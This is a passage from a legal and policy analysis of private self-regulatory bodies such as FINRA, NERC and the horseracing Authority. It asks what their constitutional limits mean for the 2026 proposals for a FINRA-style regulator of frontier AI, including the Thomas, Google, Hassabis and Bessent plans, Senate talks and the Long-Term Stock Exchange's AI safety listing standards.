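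The court issued a narrow preliminary injunction that bars FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the merits or the time to seek review has run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024). WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* notes that the judges declined to stop the expedited proceeding, so FINRA could continue hearing the case and reach a decision.

Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out that the court did not reach Alpine's principal constitutional challenges. The court also did not decide whether the Constitution requires other sanctions, such as bars on individuals, to wait for SEC review. Even the ruling on expulsion is provisional, because a preliminary injunction depends on a prediction about which side will win. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined Alpine's request to take up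 the case, which left the limited ruling in place without endorsing it.

FINRA changed some of its own rules in the same month. A firm that is "disqualified", for example because a regulator has issued certain kinds of order against it, needs FINRA's permission to remain a member. Under FINRA's *9527. Application to SEC for Review*, as amended from June 2, 2025, a refusal takes effect only after the SEC has finished its review or the deadline for seeking one has passed. Other final decisions in these eligibility cases, such as a refusal to let a firm employ a disqualified person, still apply during an appeal unless the SEC orders otherwise.

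Waiting for the SEC's decision lets a firm FINRA considers unfit keep dealing with customers, possibly for years. The SEC could reduce this risk by deciding expulsion cases before others. FINRA expelled only one firm in 2025, so this would disrupt little of the SEC's other work.

### The horse racing rules

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 replaced differing state rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety with national ones. A private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces the rules under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its board has five members from outside the industry and four from within it. Congress modeled the arrangement on the SEC's supervision of FINRA but left out an important part of that supervision.

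The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was "consistent" with the Act and the FTC's own regulations. Unlike the SEC, it had no power at that time to rewrite the rule. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit described a dispute over which horseshoes racehorses could wear. When commenters objected to the Authority's choice, the FTC told them that it had no power to question that choice.

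In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because the Authority's policy choices bound the FTC, the agency meant to supervise it. By the end of that year Congress had given the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using language from the securities laws.

The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have found that this amendment cured the problem with rulemaking. The challengers replied that an objectionable rule might bind people while the FTC was still working to change it. The Fifth Circuit thought that the FTC could prevent this, for instance by delaying when new rules take effect, and that anyone harmed in the meantime could sue then.

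These rulings suggest that Congress can let a private AI body write binding rules if an agency can reject or replace its policy choices. They do not show that every supervising agency needs the power to rewrite the private body's rules. FERC cannot rewrite a NERC standard, but it can reject one on policy grounds, which the FTC could not do with a racing rule in 2022.

### Review after the punishment begins

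The harder question is who enforces the horse racing rules. For doping cases, the Authority uses another private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which tests horses, investigates and brings charges. A trainer can be liable for a banned substance in a horse's sample without knowing how it got there. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the accused can accept the charge or contest it before an arbitrator, whose decision becomes the Authority's final decision.

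The accused can then ask an administrative law judge at the FTC to decide the case *de novo*. The FTC can review that judge's decision, also *de novo*, and may consider new evidence. This lets the FTC find facts more freely than the SEC did in John Saad's case, which the SEC decided on FINRA's record. But the FTC can decline to review a case, and sanctions apply throughout the appeal unless the judge or the FTC suspends them.

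Two weeks after a ban on one substance took effect, the Authority's investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of it that he had bought long before the ban and left there. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC refused to review it.

The appeals courts disagree about whether this is enough control.

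| Date | Ruling | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit: FTC control over rules is too weak | Congress amended the Act |
| 2023 | Sixth Circuit: amended Act is valid | Supreme Court vacated it in June 2025 |
| 2024 | Fifth Circuit: rulemaking is valid, enforcement is not | Supreme Court suspended it that October and vacated it in June 2025 |
| 2024 | Eighth Circuit: enforcement is valid | Supreme Court vacated it in June 2025 |
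| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit: Act is valid | Challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit: enforcement is invalid | Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling; the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |

SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024) records the October 2024 suspension. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the three appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, without saying that any of them had been wrong. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits each repeated their earlier answer.

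In its June 2026 opinion, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that investigating, searching, charging, punishing and suing are exercises of executive power, and the Authority can do each of them without the FTC's permission. By the time the FTC reviews a sanction, the Authority may already have searched someone's barn and stopped them from working. Many people will settle before the FTC sees the case. The court cited a woman who received a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban. She settled during her appeal, and the FTC's judge dismissed the case.

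Judge Duncan, who wrote the opinion, compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The mayor might be able to cancel a ticket later, but most people would still say the club was enforcing the speed limit.

The Sixth Circuit put more weight on powers the FTC had not yet used. The FTC could, for example, require the Authority by rule to get permission before bringing any enforcement action. The Fifth Circuit thought such a rule would contradict the Act, because Congress had given the power to investigate and sue to the Authority. An AI statute that left an agency to divide enforcement powers later might therefore be upheld in one circuit and struck down in another. Requiring the agency's permission in the statute itself would avoid this problem.

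The courts also differ about how much the challengers must prove. They attacked the Act "on its face", so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) gives an example in which it supposedly could. The Authority decides from a video of a race that a jockey struck a horse too often, and the FTC reviews the decision by watching the same video. The department argues that, in practice, the Authority has only made a recommendation.

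The example works well if the FTC stays the penalty until it has watched the video. Otherwise the jockey may serve the suspension before the FTC reviews it, and the penalty is then hard to describe as a recommendation. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the nonprofit's forecasts had no legal or practical effect until the FCC adopted them.

The Fifth Circuit's best point is that the Authority can ask a federal court to order someone to stop violating the rules, and the Act gives the FTC no part in that decision before or afterwards. *De novo* review of sanctions can't fix this. But it is less clear that a defect in the power to sue also invalidates every fine and suspension.

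The government and the Authority both asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In an August 28 brief, the Justice Department asked the Court to take that case and hold the states' petition from the Sixth Circuit in the meantime. The petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again.

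### What the racing cases mean for FINRA and NERC

The Fifth Circuit said it was not deciding whether FINRA is constitutional. But it listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokerages and enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's enforcement role, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. Only the SEC can bring civil suits to enforce the securities laws, whereas in racing only the Authority can sue.

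The Sixth Circuit had relied on older decisions that upheld the SEC's supervision of private securities regulators. The Fifth Circuit read these decisions more narrowly because, it said, they dealt mainly with rulemaking and none considered a challenge to a private body's executive power. *Alpine* is therefore an important recent test of FINRA's enforcement, although its ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion.

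The Fifth Circuit would require more agency control over a private regulator than the D.C. Circuit would. The D.C. Circuit let FINRA prosecute and judge Alpine without the SEC's permission, provided that the expulsion waited until the SEC could review it. In the horse racing case, the Fifth Circuit objected to the unsupervised investigation as well as to the penalty. Under its reasoning, delaying penalties would not be enough for an AI regulator that could search a developer's offices or demand its internal test results on its own authority.

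NERC is probably in a stronger position than the racing Authority on both points. FERC can penalize power companies itself, and NERC's penalties cannot take effect until FERC has had time to review them. FERC rarely reviews them formally, but under *Consumers' Research* an agency can give its approval easily without creating a constitutional problem. A court would still have to decide whether FERC's silence counts as approval.

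### Jury trials

Even with complete agency control, a fine might be unconstitutional if the accused is entitled to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties, so the SEC must take such cases to a federal court instead of trying them before its own judges. The Court did not decide whether the same applies to FINRA, which has no juries.

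Frank Black, whose case has gone back and forth between FINRA and the SEC since 2015, tried to extend this right to FINRA proceedings. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petitioners' Opening Brief* (2024) argued on his behalf that allegations of forgery and claims for monetary penalties resemble lawsuits that juries have traditionally decided, and that later, deferential court review cannot replace a trial. The Fourth Circuit never resolved these questions because Black's case was not yet final.

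FINRA's defenders can answer that the right to a jury restrains the government, and that FINRA is a private association whose members agree to follow its rules. The district court in *Alpine* treated FINRA as private. But membership is not a free choice for most brokerages, and the SEC, which upholds FINRA's fines, is part of the government. A similar dispute has begun in horse racing, where participants in covered races must accept the Authority's procedures. Courts have let several claims proceed, including some about jury trials, without deciding whether accepting those procedures waives the right to a jury.

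A related ruling threatens the agencies' own hearings. On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC may not decide deceptive-advertising claims in-house because they involve private rights that belong in court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Intuit Inc. v. FTC*. The decision did not concern racing or securities, but it shows that moving a case from a private regulator to a federal agency can solve a private nondelegation problem without resolving a different constitutional objection.

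So far, no Supreme Court ruling requires a jury trial before FINRA can impose a fine. If the courts did require one, an AI regulator could still test models, publish its findings and perhaps withdraw a certificate, but it might have to ask a federal court to impose fines. A company with billions of dollars at stake might care less about a fine than about an order to withdraw a model.

### Is an AI regulator unconstitutional?

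Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress cannot create such a body because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief supporting the challenger in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. In his view, FINRA's officials exercise executive power when they examine firms and enforce federal law, so the Appointments Clause should govern how they are chosen. He thinks SEC approval does not fix this, because nobody appointed the officials properly.

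The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the racing Authority in the same opinion that struck down its enforcement powers. It applied a test from a case about Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. Under that test, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law for governmental purposes and permanently controls the appointment of most of its directors. The Authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed, and it chooses its own directors, so its officials were not federal officers.

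Morgan could reply that this lets Congress avoid the Appointments Clause by hiring a private company. The Fifth Circuit answered that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this by requiring an agency to stay in control. That answer is reasonable only if courts apply the doctrine strictly. It is also one appeals court's ruling about a different organization, and the D.C. Circuit left the appointments question open in *Alpine*. Morgan's claim that there "can't be" a FINRA is therefore a prediction about what courts will decide.

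Even after a defeat on this point, Congress could create an AI regulator whose board is appointed by a federal agency, as the SEC appoints the members of the board that oversees corporate auditors. The regulator might then count as part of the government and have to follow the constitutional rules that apply to agencies. It would lose some of its independence, but government appointment would address much of Morgan's objection.

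The president has also gained more control over the agencies. MoloLamken reports that in 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC from presidential control, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A private body that answers to such an agency is now more clearly accountable to an elected official, but AI companies and the public might worry that its decisions would change with each administration.

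Carter Coal's original concern, about companies regulating their competitors, is also a problem for AI. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that self-interested people ran the racing Authority, partly because the Act bars people with financial interests in racehorses from its board. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they compete directly. If their employees could decide whether a rival's model was safe to release, the rival would have a much stronger due process argument than the horse owners did.

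### The cost in speed

Frazier accepts that Congress can use private experts but thinks the agency control the Constitution requires may defeat the purpose. A private regulator is supposed to be faster than an agency, but if an agency must approve its important decisions, the approvals, appeals and delays return. The government also has limited AI expertise compared with the companies, according to the abstract of his later paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). An agency that lacked the staff to judge a model would either take a long time or approve whatever the private body proposed.

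Under *Consumers' Research*, quick approval can be enough, which partly answers this concern. The racing Authority has also worked fairly quickly under an agency that can rewrite its rules. Its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. But that record comes from an arrangement in which most rulings need no prior approval, which the Fifth Circuit found unconstitutional.

Frazier would keep the slower procedures for the decisions that need them. Private bodies could update technical standards and carry out routine audits, while an order that suspended a model or shut a developer out of the market would come from an agency, or wait for its prompt review. Congress would set deadlines for that review in advance and name the court that would hear appeals. (He would also divide the work among several specialized bodies.)

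Who is harmed by waiting for the agency's review depends on whether the model is already in use. If a developer needs a certificate to release a new model and the private regulator refuses, the model stays off the market during the review. The developer loses money, but the public is no less safe. Now suppose the model has been on sale for a month when the regulator discovers that it can help amateurs break into hospital computers. If an order to withdraw it must wait for review, as Alpine's expulsion must, the public remains at risk, and a review as slow as the SEC's could make the order useless.

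In the second case, Congress could let the regulator recommend a withdrawal and have the agency issue a temporary order the same day. This should satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine because the agency would make the decision. A full review could follow while the order was in force. Frazier suggests that Congress could instead let a model stay in use during an appeal, with interim safeguards. Either approach would need officials who could understand the regulator's evidence within hours, and according to Frazier, the government has few of them.

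## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal SRO for AI. The main proposals for one appeared between April and July, while the government was also intervening against individual models. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report, says both companies thought the interventions were excessive. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, so no outside body ruled on how dangerous the models were. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that an executive order issued in early June did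 not compel developers to share information about their latest models.

### Four plans for a private regulator

Thomas published the first version of his plan on April 29, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June. On July 14, Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for a "Standards Body" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas published a revised design on July 30.

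| Plan | Who writes the tests | Who decides whether a model passes | Who reviews that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (July) | The SRO's technical staff, with experts on loan from developers | The SRO's enforcement staff | The SRO's board, then an agency, then a federal court |
| Google | Eventually the FARO | At first, the developer itself | Not stated |
| Hassabis | The Standards Body, at first in consultation with developers | The Standards Body, working with federal agencies and laboratories | Not stated |
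| Bessent | Unknown | Unknown | The body would report to the SEC, whose role is unclear |

Thomas, Google and Hassabis do not specify a standard of review, and the administration has not published its plan. The omission matters even in Thomas's plan, which has the clearest chain of appeals, because the agency could either redo the SRO's analysis of a model or uphold any finding that had some evidence behind it.

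Google's proposal would initially leave risk determinations with the developers. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check its compliance. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (developers' own descriptions of their models). The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO confidentially. Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

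An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had done every test it promised without asking whether those were the right tests. The D.C. Circuit faulted the SEC for relying on OCC's process in much this way when it approved the company's capital plan. Google expects the FARO to adopt technical standards later, and auditors could then examine the models themselves.

Hassabis would have the Standards Body test models from the start. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so one that submitted its model only a week before would still be cooperating. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasized.

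Suppose a model fails the biology test for giving information that its developer says is in any textbook. Under the mandatory version, the developer could change the model or keep it off the market, but Hassabis doesn't say who could hear the developer's objection to the test. He also doesn't say which agency would oversee the body.

Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter. The SEC took 106 days to approve FINRA's day-trading rule, so an agency that reviewed each update that slowly would still be considering one when the next arrived. Thomas's April proposal avoided this problem by letting minor changes, including new benchmarks, take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them. In July he wrote that the agency must approve every new rule, but he did not say whether a new benchmark would count as a rule.

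Less is known about the Bessent plan than about the other proposals. Claims Journal reported that the plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards, but that the tests, the funding and the SEC's role were unclear. Including banks could be useful because they are potential victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks and so have a reason to want stricter tests than the developers do.

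### Thomas's board and its supervisor

Thomas first proposed that a new agency recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the SRO, with a board seat for each member company. By July he preferred that the members jointly elect the industry directors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three.

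A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need majority support from the industry directors and, separately, from the sitting independent directors. For the first board, Congress would name the independent directors or set up a special selection committee. Thomas wants independent directors whom the industry respects, but this rule also lets the industry block anyone it considers too strict. On a board with five industry directors and eight independent ones, three industry directors could block a candidate. FINRA is asking the SEC to let it give up the public majority that the NASD adopted after the Nasdaq scandal, so an independent majority may not last unless Congress writes it into the statute.

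The agency could order the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own rule if the response was inadequate. FERC has the first power, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas expects an SRO without this pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. FERC's long wait for NERC to revise FAC-008 supports his view. But the threat of an agency-written rule would only work if the agency employed people who could write a competent technical rule.

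Every frontier model would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before use, even if its developer planned to use it only internally. If a developer disputed a finding by the SRO's enforcement staff, the two sides would first try to settle. Formal decisions would be rare, and the developer could appeal them to the SRO's board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court. The board would hear appeals under rules it had approved, whereas FINRA gives most appeals to a separate council.

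Thomas also changed his mind about penalties. His April proposal let the SRO suspend a model and impose fines. In July he gave it mainly lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model, and expected the agency to handle substantial fines and suspensions of released models. The July version fits the *Alpine* ruling better because a public body would make the decisions most damaging to developers. But Thomas does not say whether a model that fails its evaluation stays off the market during an appeal. He also does not describe a way for an outsider to appeal if they think the SRO has passed a dangerous model, although the agency itself could enforce the rules against the developer.

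Thomas thinks competition would make the SRO stricter, because some developer would always benefit from close scrutiny of its rivals. He also expects the agency to find a dozen or so members much easier to watch than FINRA's 3,200. The Nasdaq dealers give us reason to doubt the first argument. They were also rivals, but they pressured dealers who competed on price, and the NASD did nothing about it. The second argument is stronger, if the agency can see what happens inside each company.

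### Independence from the president

*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in 2026, lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC at will. Thomas concludes that an agency's formal independence is no longer a reason to choose it as the supervisor. He would rely instead on the independence of the SRO's private board. Only the board could remove its own members, and they would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a new president could not replace them all at once.

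The president would still control the agency, which would approve the SRO's budget and rules, hear appeals and be able to veto new directors. Thomas would limit the agency's control over rules by restricting it to listed subjects, requiring public comment and stated reasons, and allowing companies to go to court. He would also have Congress set upper and lower limits on the SRO's funding. He sets no similar limit on vetoes, so an administration could keep rejecting candidates until it got directors it liked.

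With formal independence no longer a factor, Thomas chooses the agency by expertise:

- The SEC knows how to supervise SROs but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate cyber and biological threats.
- The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission have political baggage and cultures that do not suit AI.
- The Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and the Treasury is not close enough to the technology.
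- A new independent agency would be the hardest to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

That leaves the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had also recommended building on CAISI. Thomas would separate CAISI's pre-release model testing from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and does not regulate, and turn that testing operation into a full supervising agency.

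CAISI was in a weak position to take this on. Nine days before Thomas's July article, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Congress could give CAISI explicit statutory authority to oversee an SRO, as it did for FERC over NERC in 2005. The FERC example contradicts Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with such authority, which would favor the Bessent plan if it were true.

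### Dividing up the work

Frazier opposes a single AI regulator. He suggests that Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already works on the relevant risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise one for cyberattacks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum evaluation for all the bodies. Frazier expects competition among evaluators to produce better tests, and public measures of their performance to expose the lax ones. He acknowledges that developers might look for the least demanding body.

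The division is awkward for general-purpose models. A single model might help people break into computers and also grow a virus, so two private bodies under two agencies could demand different changes to the same safeguard. Frazier also lists loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, among the real risks of frontier models, but he gives no example of an agency that would supervise tests for it.

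In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen (formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer), Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy propose dividing the work by function. People who receive no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Organizations with a record of public-interest work, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations.

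They worry about the conflict of interest that discredited credit-rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. Thomas instead proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which they would pass on to all their customers. That would weaken any one developer's influence over the SRO's budget, but much of the money would still come from the AI industry.

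Nguyen and colleagues would also require developers to commit funding and model access together for several years, including access to internal models. Developers currently grant access release by release, under nondisclosure agreements. The requirement addresses a problem that a stricter standard of review cannot solve, since even a reviewer who considers a decision afresh cannot use evidence that nobody collected.

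Their advice on certification is more deferential. Because tests of frontier models are still unreliable, they recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, not a model's score on a given day. The result would at first resemble Google's procedural audits, but with independent evaluators and guaranteed access. This is a reasonable response to poor tests, but a developer with a sound process can still misjudge a particular model.

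They also point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset. NERC's standard on critical substations is a closer precedent, and it protects sensitive evidence by keeping that evidence on the power companies' own premises. Nguyen and colleagues would instead create three levels of disclosure from the beginning: public ratings, findings shared confidentially with the developer, and classified details of what a model can do.

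### Objections to letting industry write the rules

Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Their approval suggests that the plan is politically feasible, but it is weak evidence that the plan would restrain them.

Kahn also collected complaints about FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labeled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, whose business involves finding fault with brokerages, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA restricted none.

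The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis would make review mandatory once the tests proved effective, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they had. If the developers had a say, they could keep review voluntary by finding fault with the tests.

On September 16, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding safety standards. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they also called for mandatory independent audits and asked Congress to let states add stricter rules.

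Google's plan clearly fails this test, at least in its early years, because developers would write their own frameworks and the audits would be voluntary. Thomas's plan is a closer case. Industry experts would help draft the rules, but independent directors would hold most of the votes and a government agency would have to approve every rule. Someone who expects the agency to examine the drafts carefully could accept that as government standard-setting. The signatories might not, given that the SEC first approved OCC's capital plan by relying on OCC's analysis instead of doing its own.

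Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory create an ordinary agency with the same advantages as an SRO, including industry funding, faster procedures and much higher pay. He favors an SRO because Congress has never done so. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. His argument depends on politics, so it would be much weaker if a serious accident made Congress willing to pay such salaries.

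Critics also object that the FARO would cover too few risks. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem, since the FARO would deal only with national security and public safety risks from the most advanced models. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. But a regulator that also covered those issues would need far more kinds of expertise, most of which would not help it judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

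### Letting an agency or a court decide

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a public regulator. In an essay, he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold Thomas uses, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risks.

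The framework lists four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and model assessments, but do not require the regular risk reports or independent evaluations the company proposes. It wants federal law to override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covers, leaving subjects such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

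The effect of a power to block models would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. That doubt would probably not be enough to block Astra if the government had to prove the model was dangerous. But it could keep Astra off the market if OpenAI had to prove the model was safe, just as the SEC's doubts were enough to defeat OCC's capital plan.

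Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over another approach. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 11 that developers would be responsible for designing safe products. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

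The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. If Congress set no special standard, a court would probably apply arbitrary-and-capricious review rather than decide for itself whether a model was safe.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she released on October 7. NIST would write the standards, government and outside experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models can help with biological weapons, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell had not decided how to enforce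 the standards. Because NIST is not a regulator, she would also have to give someone the power to act on a failed test.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that includes independent verification organizations and would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

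### Progress by December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The principles Cantwell published in October did not include legislative text.

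The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI SRO, but it stalled too, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had wanted his Standards Body running before the end of the year.

Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims while they wrote testing guidelines. CAISI would approve the guidelines, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow them. But developers could decline to join, and only Congress could make membership mandatory and the rules binding.

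## A stock exchange's AI safety rules before the SEC

Stock exchanges are already SROs, so they can propose AI safety rules without waiting for Congress to create a new regulator, as the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) has done. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (December 1, 2026) reports that the standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. The SEC's role in the Bessent plan is still unclear, but the Securities Exchange Act already defines its role in a filing like this one.

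### The exchange and its proposal

The entrepreneur Eric Ries founded LTSE in 2016 to counter short-term thinking at large companies. According to CFO Brew's *The stock exchange that asked the SEC for quarterly reporting changes* (2026), the SEC approved the exchange in 2019, and trading began in September 2020.

LTSE's existing listing rules offer a model for the new ones. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) describes a requirement that listed companies develop and publish certain long-term policies. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021) reports that companies must publicly explain which stakeholders they consider critical, their environmental impact, and how they tie executives' and directors' pay to long-term goals. LTSE's *Listing Standards* presents the principles behind the rule as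 a framework for each company to build its own policies. A company that doesn't meet the requirement can lose its listing.

An independent examination would add a check on what a company writes about itself, and the strength of that check would depend on what the examination covers. Suppose a company's policy promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An examiner could just confirm that the company ran the tests, like the auditors in Google's plan. A more ambitious examiner could ask whether the tests were good enough to detect the ability. The most ambitious could look at the results and decide whether the company was right to release the model. Only this last examiner would be reviewing a risk determination.

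Accountants use the word "examination" for work that leads to a formal opinion on whether a company's statement is accurate under stated criteria. An examiner doing this for an AI company would test the evidence rigorously but accept the criteria as given, even if the company had written weak ones for itself. On an annual schedule, some new models would also not be examined until after their release.

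The proposal is at the first stage of the section 19(b) process, in which the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC issued its notice of Rule 14.425 on July 8, 2019, 13 days after LTSE filed it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend its Rules* (2026) came this June, also 13 days after LTSE filed the change it covers. If the SEC publishes the AI standards in mid-December and uses every extension, it will have until about mid-August 2027 to decide.

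### What the SEC may consider

To decide whether an exchange's rule is consistent with the Act, the SEC turns mainly to section 6(b). Paragraph 5 requires an exchange to design its rules to do the following:

- prevent fraud and manipulation
- promote "just and equitable principles of trade"
- foster cooperation among the people who clear, settle and process trades
- remove impediments to a free and open market
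- "in general, to protect investors and the public interest"

The same paragraph prohibits rules designed to discriminate unfairly between companies, customers or brokers. It also prohibits an exchange from using its powers under the Act to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes or to running the exchange.

The SEC can therefore ask whether investors need the information, whether the examiner would be independent enough for them to trust the result, and whether the standards treat different kinds of company fairly. When it considers the public interest, section 3(f) requires it to also consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. It must check LTSE's assurances on all these points, because the D.C. Circuit faulted it for accepting OCC's assurances about its capital plan without checking them. The commissioners can't reject the standards just because they would prefer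 a different AI policy.

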